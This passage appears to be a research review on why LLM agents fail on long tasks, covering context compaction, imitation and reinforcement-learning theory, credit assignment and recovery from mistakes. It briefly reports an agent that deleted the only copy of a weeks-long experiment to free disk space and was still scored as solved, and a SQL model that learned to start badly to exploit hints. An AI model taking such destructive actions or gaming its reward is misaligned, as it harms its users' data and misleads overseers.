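Longer tasks usually involve both more steps and more text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separated the two by running tasks of 2 to 32 steps with a normal history, a compressed history, and a history padded with extra text. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by 36% with the normal history, 33% with the padded one, and 50% with the compressed one. The difference between the normal and padded histories was small enough to be chance. Padding lowered success at every length but didn't make the decline steeper, while compression did. So in these tasks, agents failed more as tasks got longer because there were more dependent steps.

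Results may differ when the history is much longer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which web agents succeeded at 40% to 50% of short tasks but less than 10% of the same tasks when they were placed within a longer history. The necessary information was still in the context window, but the agents mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. Length may not be the only cause, because the longer history in such a test can also contain distractions. In the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a model's own past errors lowered its accuracy separately from length.

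### When the harness summarizes the history

Many agents use compaction to avoid filling the context window, replacing older history with something shorter, often a summary written by a model. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the model has to judge which information will matter later. In Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other coding agents, each new summary builds on the last one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that repeated compaction can therefore only discard more information. Some systems keep the full history in a separate store, where the agent can look up what the summary left out.

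Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on what compaction does, in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated applications in which an agent can look up lost information again. At 590 points where the harness had summarized the history, they restored the application's state and let the same model continue, both with the recent history intact and with the summary. The environment blocked or rejected the agent's first action about 11 percentage points more often with the summary. From the second action on, the agent also repeated earlier calls noticeably more often. Because both continuations started from the same state, harder tasks can't explain the difference.

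Summaries also made the agent less likely to stop when it had finished. Min and colleagues sampled the model's next action ten times at the last decision before a run ended, using each kind of history. At the smallest window, it chose to stop in 67% of samples with the full history, 77% with only the most recent messages, and 45% with a summary. Summarizing still solved more tasks than dropping old messages at the tightest limit (73% against 42%), but it did no better at three looser limits.

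Success fell most on the longer tasks as the window shrank, which fits the idea that damage builds up with each summary. But these experiments used one model, MiniMax-M3, with windows of 16,000 tokens or less. The paired continuations lasted only five actions, so they show that compaction causes wasted steps, but not how many runs fail because of them.

A faulty summary can also cause an error much later. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. The agent couldn't tell which entries were observations and which were the summarizing model's inferences. But compaction may not have caused all 29 failures. After compaction an agent gets most of its plans from the summary, so a failing action would often match an entry even if the summary had accurately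 recorded an earlier mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also cautions that a task may fail after compaction even when compaction didn't contribute to the failure.

### Training agents to manage their context

If bad summaries cause late errors, training a model to write better ones should prevent some of those errors. Min and colleagues cite two methods from 2025, ReSum and SUPO, that train an agent to summarize along with the rest of its behavior. Context-Folding lets an agent work on a subtask in a separate branch, then reduce the branch to a short summary when it finishes.

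A better summary at step 40 would reduce errors from step 41 onward, just as avoiding an early mistake would, even if the agent were no better at the work in those later steps. Researchers could test where the improvement came from by giving the old and new models the same summary and letting both continue.

Some of the benefit doesn't require training the agent. Min and colleagues changed only the instructions for writing summaries, choosing versions that led to fewer blocked and repeated actions. The agent then succeeded more often on AppWorld than it did with existing compression methods. The same instructions also helped another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which then did better overall than it had with its full history.

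Poor context management can also disrupt reinforcement learning. In one training run that *T1* (2026) describes, the requested summaries didn't fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, so the harness used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents then repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limit. A penalty for long runs would not have fixed the problem, because agents would still have lost the record of what they had done.

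### Web agents before and after training

In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (ICML workshop, 2026), GRPO training improved how often agents finished much more than how often they answered correctly. The questions had several parts and required agents to combine facts from different pages. The base model was WebExplorer-8B, a small web agent, and each run was limited to 16,000 tokens of context and 16 rounds.

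The best trained model gave a final answer to 144 of 150 test questions (96.0%), up from 76 (50.7%). Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit and penalizes both missing and unsupported facts, rose from 0.249 to 0.453. But it answered only 50 questions (33.3%) completely correctly, up from 33 (22.0%).

The table gives the number of runs, out of 150, for the base model and three models trained on different mixtures of tasks. The last column shows the best model. A run can appear in more than one failure row.

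| | Base model | Human-checked tasks | Half automatic | Two thirds automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a final answer | 76 | 133 | 137 | 144 |
| Completely correct | 33 | 47 | 46 | 50 |
| Search loop | 36 | 42 | 43 | 25 |
| Stopped early with an incomplete answer | 16 | 34 | 29 | 39 |
| Found the facts but combined them wrongly | 8 | 20 | 23 | 18 |

Early stopping and failed synthesis both became more common after training, in large part because more runs gave an answer, and only those runs can fail in these ways. Among runs that gave an answer, early stopping went from 21% to between 21% and 27%, and failed synthesis from 11% to between 13% and 17%. The rest of the increase may come from harder questions that the base model never finished.

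A larger context window didn't solve these problems. One trained agent, looking for a journal's editors, repeated nearly the same search in rounds 7 to 12 and got back a page it had already found in round 3. With a window of 64,000 tokens, its partial score on that question rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but it still looped. Across all the questions, the larger window slightly lowered the F1 of all three trained models. In another run with the larger window, the agent found the different submission deadlines for a conference's tracks, then gave all eight tracks the same date.

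The agents also rarely ran out of rounds. The trained models typically used 7 or 8 of their 16 rounds, and only 6 to 12 of the 150 runs reached the limit. The reward is a more likely cause of early stopping, because it gave credit for format and productive tool use as well as correctness. One agent received 0.8 for finishing with nothing correct. Another found two of the seven items in a list, stopped after five rounds and received 1.58.

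### Do agents behave differently near a limit?

The web agents stopped with half their rounds unused, but stopping early doesn't by itself show that the limit changed their behavior. A cleaner test would be to restart an agent from the same state, tell it in some runs that it has 5 steps left and in others that it has 50, and compare what it does.

Agents sometimes take drastic action when they hit a limit. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that got the message "No space left on device" while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as solved, so a study that looked only at failed runs would have missed the deletion. The limit in this case was disk space, not context, and one case doesn't show how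 common such behavior is.

### Runs cut off at a limit

On some benchmarks, most failed runs end at a limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit. It breaks down 660 unresolved runs, somewhat fewer than the 732 its results imply. In 518 of these (78%), the agent was still working when time ran out, and in 19% it had stopped early. The share of timeouts is high partly by design, because the team adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for one model within 90 minutes. A time limit also counts against models that respond slowly, even if they make no more mistakes than faster ones.

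The agents in these runs had made very different amounts of progress. Of all 782 runs, 241 earned almost no credit, while 90 came close to passing, with scores between 0.75 and 0.95. Some agents probably just needed more time, but others would have failed however long they ran.

A larger step budget can help distinguish failed runs from unfinished ones. On *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200, so many runs that looked like failures at step 100 just needed more steps. At 200 steps, 29 of the 47 remaining failures had hit the limit. In the other 18, the agent often collected the information but ended the run without writing the document it had been asked for.

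An agent may go wrong long before its run reaches the limit. In the worst o3-mini run on Vending-Bench, the model began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so none of them worked. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run reached its limit of 2,000. The agent had stopped functioning about a third of the way through, but measuring failure by the end of the run would put it at message 2,000, and a limit of 4,000 might have moved it to message 4,000.

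Studies of timing should therefore record how each run ended separately from when its first mistake occurred. If a cut-off run contains a mistake, the mistake counts at the step where the agent made it. If it contains none, the run counts as error-free up to the limit and as neither a success nor a failure after that, which survival analysts call censoring. The usual methods assume that censored runs would have continued like the others, which is doubtful here because agents on hard tasks often work more slowly. But leaving these runs out, as Zhao and colleagues did with runs that broke off, can also bias the results. Crashes, such as the content-filter failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues found, need their own category because the harness or the provider ended those runs.

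The difference between where a run goes wrong and where it ends matters when comparing a model before and after training. Suppose a base model makes a fatal mistake at step 8 and stops at step 20. After training, it makes the same mistake at step 8 but continues until the harness stops it at step 50. The run now ends 30 steps later, although the fatal mistake happens at the same step.

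## Why would training help some parts of a run more than others?

Training might help some parts of a run more than others because of how often the agent practices each step, whose runs it learns from, how errors at different points affect the reward, or how long the training tasks are. These causes would produce different patterns, and some of them work against each other.

### Few practice runs reach the late steps in good shape

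Suppose an agent gets 5% of steps wrong and any error ruins the run. If it does 1,000 practice runs, all of them include the first step, but only about 46 get through step 60 without an error. Reinforcement learning then has plenty of examples of good and bad early steps but very few of good late steps, so early steps should improve first and late steps should stay weak.

The other 954 runs may continue past step 60, but they mostly give the agent practice at acting in a run that is already lost. *Long-MDR* (2026), a method for training research agents, was designed to address this problem. Early in training, agents in long runs often lost the right line of research and then took many poor actions. The method therefore starts with a small allowance of tool calls and raises it to 75 turns as the agent improves. When an agent had all 75 turns from the start, its validation score was at first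 close to that of an agent with 25 turns, and then declined. *KLong* (2026) also extends the time limit in stages.

Outcome rewards make the shortage worse, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on chains of school math problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. Before training, the model solved 3.57% of five-problem chains. At that rate, if it attempts each chain eight times, all eight attempts will fail on at least about three quarters of the chains.

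Training only on single problems or only on five-problem chains did not improve performance on long chains, but increasing the length one problem at a time did. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.70% to 15.55%, which gave the next stage more successes to learn from. The model wrote out each chain in one reply, without tools, so the setting is simpler than an agent's.

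If lack of practice is the cause, the weakness should be temporary. Once the error rate falls to 1%, about 547 of 1,000 runs complete the first 60 steps without an error, 12 times as many as before. Improvement would then spread from the start of the run toward the end.

Having little practice at late steps should matter less when they need the same skills as early ones. Adding a number to a total is the same operation at turn 5 and turn 50, so practice at one helps with the other. But checking finished work and deciding when to stop happen mostly at the end, and an agent that rarely gets there without serious mistakes has few chances to learn them.

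### Copying an expert's runs

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this shortage because a recording of a complete expert run includes the last step as well as the first. But the recordings contain few of the situations that the model being trained creates through its own actions. For example, if the expert always checks which folder it is in, the recordings don't show what to do after building half a website in the wrong folder.

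In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage this can do. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the argument. Suppose a task has H steps, and in situations from the expert's runs the student departs from the expert's action with probability ε. After its first departure the student may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A departure at step 1 can therefore cost H steps, a departure at step 2 can cost H − 1, and so on. The expected loss is at most

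ε × (H + (H − 1) + ... + 1) = ε × H(H + 1) / 2,

which grows with the square of the length. With ε = 0.1%, the student loses up to about 5 steps in a 100-step task and up to about 20 in a 200-step task. If it returned to the expert's path after each departure, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 steps. Ross and Bagnell showed that quadratic growth can really happen, even in an environment with only three states.

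The quadratic bound applies when every step counts toward the score. If only final success counts, as in most agent tasks, the loss can't exceed the chance of making any departure, which is at most εH, or 10% for the 100-step task. With either kind of scoring, imitation should make first mistakes rarer but do little to improve recovery. The agent would still perform poorly after a mistake, and more of the steps late in a run come after one.

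In DAgger, a remedy that Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the student acts and the expert says what it would have done in each situation the student reached. The student then trains on the expert's answers too, and the process repeats. The loss under DAgger grows with μ × H, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterward. When an expert can repair any mistake with little added loss, μ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to length. When a mistake can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of some data, μ can be as large as H and the quadratic growth returns.

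Reinforcement learning also trains a model on situations its own mistakes created, but it gives a reward instead of the expert's answer. We would therefore expect reinforcement learning after imitation to improve recovery from mistakes most, which fits what Zhu and colleagues found in small models.

Foster and colleagues showed that imitation doesn't have to get worse with length. The idea is easiest to see if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the student is one of a fixed list of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. Take a candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a share δ of runs. It matches all n recorded runs with probability

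(1 − δ)ⁿ,

which soon becomes tiny. The candidates that survive have a δ of at most about log(number of candidates) / n, and H doesn't appear in that expression. A longer run gives a bad candidate more chances to go wrong, but a longer recording also gives more chances to catch it.

This works if the student uses the same policy at every step. If it had to learn a separate policy for each step, the number of candidate policies would grow with the length of the task, and the dependence on length would return. Language models fit this condition fairly well because they use the same weights throughout a run. Their usual training objective, the logarithmic loss, is also the one in the theorem. In experiments, imitation of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player didn't get worse as the tasks got longer. The result for text generation was largely the same, though less clear-cut.

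Other conditions are harder to meet. A small model copying a large one may be unable to reproduce its behavior. If the expert's choices vary randomly, quadratic growth can return when every step counts toward the score. The theorem also assumes that the expert's recordings are as long as the tasks the student will face.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, after fine-tuning on recordings of four-stage workflows, completed every four-stage task but only 25% of eight-stage tasks and no sixteen-stage ones. Even when given a correct history, the model chose the right action after stage four only 68.8% of the time in the eight-stage tasks and 50.4% in the sixteen-stage tasks, so its own earlier mistakes can't explain those errors. They may come from its never having practiced anything past stage four, though the longer tasks also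 put more material in its context.

### When a repaired mistake costs nothing

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, divide the shared credit that GRPO gives each step into three parts:

result − average result = luck after the step + the step's own contribution + the effect of the agent's position before the step.

Suppose the average success rate is 50%, and an agent has reached a position from which it would succeed 90% of the time. It takes a careless step that cuts its chance to 70%, then succeeds anyway. The step gets a credit of +0.5, made up of +0.4 for the good position, −0.2 for the step itself and +0.3 for luck. Training on this run makes the careless step more likely. Over many runs, though, the position and the luck should largely average out, because neither favors one action over another in the same situation. Shared credit therefore mainly slows learning, at early and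 late steps alike.

Even with perfect credit assignment, training would do less to prevent early errors than late ones, because an early error that the agent later repairs doesn't lower the outcome reward. In the three-state model of clean, contaminated and failed runs, if a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovery and a 5% chance of permanent failure at each step, the agent recovers from an early error about 83% of the time. The error therefore lowers the chance of success by about 17 percentage points. An uncorrected error at the last step lowers it by 100 points, because no time remains to fix it. As the agent gets better at repairs, early errors reduce its chance of success even less.

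If this explanation is right, late steps and recovery should improve while first steps stagnate or get worse, which is the opposite of what the practice shortage predicts. Two experiments changed how much an early turn gains from what follows it, and in both, the change had a large effect on the first attempt.

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The model had three turns to improve each kernel and received a reward for correctness and speed after every turn. The standard setup credited each turn with its own reward plus the rewards of all later turns. This training produced better first kernels than training on single attempts did. When the team credited each turn with only its own reward, first-turn performance fell substantially.

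Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learns from the later rewards to write first kernels that are good to build on. Two simpler effects probably contribute. A kernel that works from the first turn can be rewarded three times, so adding up the rewards favors getting it right early. And when most first kernels fail, the later rewards still help distinguish the promising failures from the rest.

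In *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model turns questions into database queries. During training, it had up to four attempts and got hints about the error after each failure. A correct query earned 2 points on the first attempt, 1 on the second, 0.5 on the third and 0.25 on the fourth. In the final test, the model got no hints and could not revise its query. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on two sets of questions.

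| | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.3% | 79.7% |
| Trained on single attempts | 61.2% | 84.8% |
| Trained on several attempts, late success worth less | 64.3% | 87.1% |
| Trained on several attempts, late success worth the same | 47.5% | 61.3% |

Without the decay, the model learned to rely on the hints, and its first attempts became worse than they had been before training, even though the total reward kept rising.

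However, part of the reward in this experiment favored poor starts. It added up to 1 point for improvement between the first query and the last, and deducted 0.25 if there was none. A model that was right immediately therefore lost 0.25, while one that started badly and fixed its query gained. With the decay in place, being right the first time usually still earned the most. Without the decay, starting badly and then fixing the query always earned more for correctness and improvement combined. An ordinary outcome reward doesn't penalize a repaired mistake, but it doesn't add points for one either, so it should do less damage to early steps. The hints also came from comparing the model's query with the right answer, and agents seldom get help that good.

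### Short and long training tasks

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested whether length alone disrupts reinforcement learning. Its tasks shared the same rules and kind of reasoning but needed different numbers of actions. A Sudoku with more empty cells, for instance, takes more moves but no new rules. Longer tasks made training severely unstable. The agents had more chances to make mistakes, and it was harder to work out which decisions had led to success.

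Two changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation: letting the agent use higher-level actions that combined several moves, and dividing the goal into subgoals. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a summary of the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and artificially lengthening the tasks again during training eventually caused a collapse.

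In a later test, *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) varied the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its success on Sudokus that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. On the longer puzzles, success was lower and differed less between versions of the model, which leaves training with little information about which weight changes would help.

Agents that Kim and colleagues trained on shorter tasks could often solve longer ones without further training, which they call horizon generalization. Better accuracy per step should explain some of this. If training on 10-step tasks raises accuracy per step from 95% to 99.5%, success rises from 60% to 95% on those tasks and from 13% to 82% on 40-step tasks, provided that step 40 is no harder than step 4. In that case, training on short tasks would improve late steps as much as early ones.

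That condition often doesn't hold. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, models that had to find shortest paths handled unfamiliar maps well but consistently failed on longer problems. In the experiment by Motwani and colleagues, the untrained model solved 83% of single problems but only 20% of chains of three. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 57% of those chains. Training on single problems raised accuracy on chains of two only from 35% to 39%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that long chains need extra skills that single problems don't teach, such as keeping track of intermediate values. A Sudoku board, by contrast, shows the agent everything it has filled in so far, which may be part of why transfer worked better there.

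Training on long runs can also cause errors late in a run. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained on runs of different lengths. Agents trained on the shortest runs gave up too early, while those trained on the longest kept going too long. On a task involving the text editor Vim, the agent labeled 8K succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13 steps. The 16K agent, which was trained on longer runs, succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23 steps.

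When the 16K agent failed at another task, writing a simple web scraper, it often had a working script and then noticed a small formatting problem. It either tried repeatedly to fix the problem or broke the script with a new error. Eight attempts per task are too few to measure the difference precisely, but an agent that had stopped earlier could not have made these mistakes. The same persistence helped on tasks that needed a lot of recovery.

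### Giving some turns more weight

If training neglects some turns, one response is to give them more weight. *ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) trains a small student model on its own runs while a larger teacher model scores each word the student writes. As in DAgger, the teacher's guidance covers situations created by the student's own mistakes. The student learns mainly from the teacher early in training, then gradually shifts to learning mainly from the outcome reward.

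The teacher's guidance gets more weight at turns where the two models disagree strongly or the student is unsure. Both quantities are scaled from 0 to 1 within each run, and the weight of a turn is

w = 1 − (1 − disagreement) × (1 − uncertainty),

so either one is enough to make the weight high. Disagreement alone misses some late turns. By then the teacher is also working from the student's flawed history, and the two models can agree even if the student hasn't learned what to do.

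Under ordinary distillation, which weights all turns equally, the student became more certain at early turns during training but stayed uncertain at later ones. This fits the explanation that the student gets less practice at later turns. But only runs that haven't finished earlier reach those turns, and these have often already gone wrong, which could also explain the uncertainty.

On ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, the turn with the highest weight came in the first fifth of the run in 92% of failed runs and 56% of successful ones. On average, it came 6.7% of the way through failed runs and 21.3% of the way through successful ones. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that early decisions often determine failure.

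Run length could explain most of the difference. A failed ALFWorld run normally continues to the 50-turn limit, while the trained model's success rate and average run length suggest that its successful runs lasted about 16 turns. At these lengths, both averages correspond to roughly the third or fourth turn. The weight also measures disagreement and uncertainty, which can occur at a turn where the agent does nothing wrong. The 92% figure is therefore weak evidence that failures begin early.

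With the full method, a student with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded on 80% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 31% after GRPO alone. Most of that gain came from having a teacher, since ordinary distillation reached 73%. Removing the turn weights lowered the score from 80% to 76%, a difference of six tasks out of 128. For a student with 4 billion parameters, removing them changed the result by only one task. Averaged over three model sizes and two benchmarks, the weights added about 3 percentage points.

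RTPO trains on the last turn of a run first and works backward. It records a complete run and saves the environment at every turn. From the saved state at the last turn, the model tries several responses, and training favors those that lead to better results. The method then moves back one turn and does the same, with the newly trained model completing the rest of the run. A good early step is more likely to get credit this way, because the model has already practiced the steps that follow it. All the attempts at a turn also start from the same state, so differences in starting position can't distort the comparison.

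With Qwen3-8B, RTPO averaged 61.7 across eight sets of math and knowledge questions, compared with 53.7 for GRPO, 57.7 for a turn-by-turn method called SeeUPO, and 37.0 before training. RTPO therefore led GRPO by 8.0 points and SeeUPO by 4.0. The paper's headline improvements of 21.50% and 10.76% are larger because they are differences between the methods' percentage gains over the untrained model.

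Better credit may account for only part of that lead. RTPO also fixes a mismatch in the other methods, where the model acts on a shortened history but training evaluates its choices using the full one. The mismatch grows as the history gets longer, so it could make training less effective for later turns. When every method used the full history, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four math benchmarks, compared with 78.2% for ARPO, the best alternative. RTPO was two questions ahead of ARPO on one 30-question set and two behind on another.

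Restarting from every turn would also take a lot of computation in long tasks. Seven attempts from each turn of a 100-turn run would take about 35,000 turns, compared with 800 for eight ordinary attempts.

### Telling the causes apart

ATOD and RTPO both raised overall scores, but a higher score doesn't show which steps had been weak or why. The possible causes need different tests.

| Possible cause | What should stay weak | How to test it |
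|---|---|---|
| Few practice runs reach late steps | Late steps, even with no earlier mistake | Start the old and new models from the same error-free late states |
| The model copied expert runs | Steps after its own mistakes | Start both models just after a mistake |
| Repaired errors cost nothing | Early steps | Retrain with a smaller reward for late success and compare first actions |
| Training tasks were too short | Steps beyond the training length | Retrain on longer tasks and compare the same late steps |

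More than one cause can operate in the same training run, and which one matters most may change as training continues. At first the agent seldom succeeds, so the shortage of practice on late steps matters most, and early steps improve. Once the agent can repair most of its mistakes, it has less to gain from avoiding them. Something like this may have happened in *Progress-SQL*. When late success earned the same reward as early success, the average number of attempts per question fell early in training, then rose back to a high level.

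## Does reinforcement learning make every step better?

Zhu and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward and scored its steps before and after. They found that training improved the steps mainly after mistakes and late in a run.

### Starting from the same state

Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained using GRPO, with a reward only for the whole run. They collected states from the middle of runs, half from the base model's runs and half from the trained model's. Each state includes the history so far and the latest observation. Each model proposed 16 next actions from every state, and the team compared the average quality of the two sets. They used the same states for both models because training changes which tasks an agent is still working on at a given turn and how well those tasks are going, which would make a comparison of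 ordinary runs misleading.

They chose two tasks in which a program can score a single action. In FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. The program works backward from the goal to find the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play from then on and taking off 5% for each further turn. If the goal is worth 1, a move that leaves the agent five moves away is worth 0.95⁵, or 0.77. A move in the wrong direction might leave it seven moves away and be worth 0.70, and a move into a hole is worth 0.

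In DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes a program, sees its results on a set of tests, and revises it, for up to ten turns. Each turn's score is the share of tests that the new program passes.

### Better after mistakes

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States after an injected error where it acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
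| Tasks the base model completed after an injected error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Tasks the trained model completed after an injected error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The first row doesn't necessarily mean that the base model acted better in most ordinary states, because Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties. Ties could be common in FrozenLake if both models often pick the best move. If the models tied in 20% of states, the base model would have been better in only 37.2%, fewer than the trained model. The result for DeepCoder-MT is also close to an even split, and with about 500 states the difference could easily be chance. But the team also compared average scores, which don't depend on ties, and found that the trained model's was no higher than the base model's and slightly lower in places.

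The team created the error states by making mistakes on the agent's behalf. In FrozenLake, they took a random move and kept the result if it led away from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, edit the agent's program, and kept the edit if the program then failed more tests. The trained model responded better in about two thirds of these states, and the step scores in the first two rows show that training helped more after errors than elsewhere. The trained model also completed more of the tasks from these states, but the last two rows can't show whether that gain was larger after errors, because the team reports no matching completion rates from ordinary states.

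The trained model also did better relative to the base model later in the run. It was slightly behind early on, then moved ahead. The team measured position in the run as a fraction of the turn limit. The later lead may be the same effect as the advantage after errors, because an agent still working on its eighth program has normally already written seven that failed.

Single-step performance declined gradually during training. The team kept a fixed set of 512 states for each task and scored the model's next actions from them at intervals. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, while the step score fell by 0.097, or about ten percentage points of the tests. FrozenLake showed the same pattern. However, the states all came from the base model's runs. As training changed the model, those histories became less like its own, which may account for some of the decline. The comparison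 in the table avoids this problem by taking half its states from each model.

Zhu and colleagues found that the probabilities the base model gave to its own terminal commands and to the trained model's largely overlapped. Over a whole successful run, though, the trained model gave its own output a far higher probability than the base model did. They suggest that the trained model succeeds more often because it is better at putting together a long series of actions, each of which the base model might also have taken. This evidence is indirect. The figures for whole runs include the model's written reasoning, while those for commands don't, so part of the shift could be a change in how the model words its reasoning.

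### Can a low-scoring step be a good one?

Both scores can underrate a sensible action. An agent unsure what a programming problem requires might submit a program mainly to learn from the test results. Or it might abandon a slow program that passes most tests and try a better method that still has a small bug. Either choice lowers the score for that turn but may lead to a correct program sooner.

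The FrozenLake values have a different weakness because they assume perfect play after each move. The shortest route may run between two holes, and a model that sometimes slips up would do better to go around them. If training taught the agent to take safer routes, its moves would score lower even though it reached the goal more often. Zhu and colleagues could check for this by letting each model finish the task many times after each candidate move, then scoring the move by how often the model succeeded.

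### Success with fewer turns

If training mainly improves recovery, a trained agent should need enough turns to recover in. To test this, the team used Pass@(K,T), a measure that Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, had introduced. It is the probability that at least one of K separate runs solves a task when each run can last at most T turns. To estimate it, researchers run the agent n times with that limit and count the successes, c. Then

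Pass@(K,T) = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that K runs picked at random from the n would all be failures. With three successes in ten runs, Pass@(2,T) is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on DeepCoder-MT with eight attempts per task. The last row shows BudgetMix, a training method that Zhu and colleagues propose.

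| | 25% of the turn limit | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.0% | 43.5% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 29.2% | 48.0% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 38.1% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 61.2% |

Ordinary GRPO added almost 11 points when the model had the full ten turns, but the trained model did worse than the base model when it had only a quarter of those turns. The tasks were still solvable under the shorter limit, since one good program is enough to solve any of them.

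The same thing happened across four tasks and two model sizes, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With a quarter of the turns, the model trained with ordinary GRPO was behind in seven of the eight combinations of task and size, and level in the other. With half the turns or more, it was ahead in all eight. These results don't depend on scoring single steps, so they support the main finding independently. But the prompt told the models how many turns they had, and the trained models had only been trained with the full number, which may partly explain why they did badly with a short limit.

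Zhai and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a 7-billion-parameter search agent, where the better model depended on the number of attempts. On questions that needed two linked searches, the base model was slightly ahead with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but with 64 attempts the trained model solved 81% of the questions and the base model 77%. They conclude that training let the agent solve new questions, but this rests on very few cases. The trained model solved five questions that the base model never solved, and the reverse was true for one question. Neither model gained much from more than two searches, so longer runs don't always help a trained agent.

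### Training with varying limits

BudgetMix changes only the turn limit during training. For each task, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns, and tells the model the limit. A run that hits the limit without succeeding gets no reward.

This gives quick solutions a higher average reward. Suppose an agent works the same way whatever the limit. If it needs 35% of the full number of turns, it finishes in time under seven of the ten limits, so it earns the reward 70% of the time. A solution that needs 95% of the turns earns the reward only 10% of the time. *Progress-SQL* achieved something similar by directly giving late success a smaller reward.

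Averaged over all the tasks, both model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat training at the full turn limit by 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the turns and by 1.3 points with all of them. With BudgetMix, the step score also stopped falling during training. On ordinary states, the model trained with BudgetMix acted better than the base model, whereas the model trained with ordinary GRPO did not.

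These results fit the idea that outcome rewards do little to improve early steps because the agent can make up for a poor start later. Part of the gain with few turns may come from practice with short limits. But such practice wouldn't fully explain the better step scores, because the team measured them on states from throughout the runs.

### Injected mistakes and real ones

The injected errors in FrozenLake were unusually easy to fix. Each one moved the agent away from the goal, so stepping back to the previous square was always one of the best next moves. A model that had learned only to undo its last move would do very well on this test. Many real mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone. Zhu and colleagues themselves treat their injected errors as stand-ins for real ones.

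They also tested mistakes that the models had made themselves. They took 191 points where a tool call had just failed in runs on BFCL, a set of tasks that require calls to software tools. About half came from each model's runs. The trained model corrected the call with its next action in 41.4% of cases, and the base model in 27.2%. This is better evidence that training improves recovery, although a failed call is a visible mistake and usually comes with an error message.

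Reinforcement learning also improves recovery from errors in mathematical reasoning. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), researchers changed one digit in the last step of 193 partly finished solutions. Before training, the model recovered without openly correcting the digit in 7.8% of cases. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it did so in 40% to 46%, depending on the training run.

Results from whole runs are more mixed. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after outcome-only training on three kinds of task. Among runs with at least one failed action, the success rate rose in four of six combinations of model and task and fell in two. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 8.2% to 21.0% on ALFWorld's household tasks but fell from 49.3% to 26.2% on math problems that the model attempted with Python.

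This comparison doesn't test the model from the same states before and after training. The share of math runs with an error rose from 30.0% to 38.4% after training, so the trained model was probably making errors on different, perhaps harder, problems. The fall in recovery therefore doesn't show that the model became worse at recovering. The share of runs with an error rose in four of the six combinations, which agrees with the finding that outcome rewards don't reliably prevent mistakes.

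Models can get better at recovering from mistakes without reinforcement learning, or even training aimed at recovery. *PivotOPD* (2026) replayed 72 serious mistakes eight times each with several versions of Qwen3-8B. The untrained model recovered in 8.3% of replays, and a version trained by ordinary distillation from a teacher model recovered in 20.3%. A version trained only to prevent such mistakes recovered in 45.8%, and one trained on both prevention and recovery recovered in 72.7%. Prevention training probably helps with recovery because an agent that knows the right action can take it before or after a mistake.

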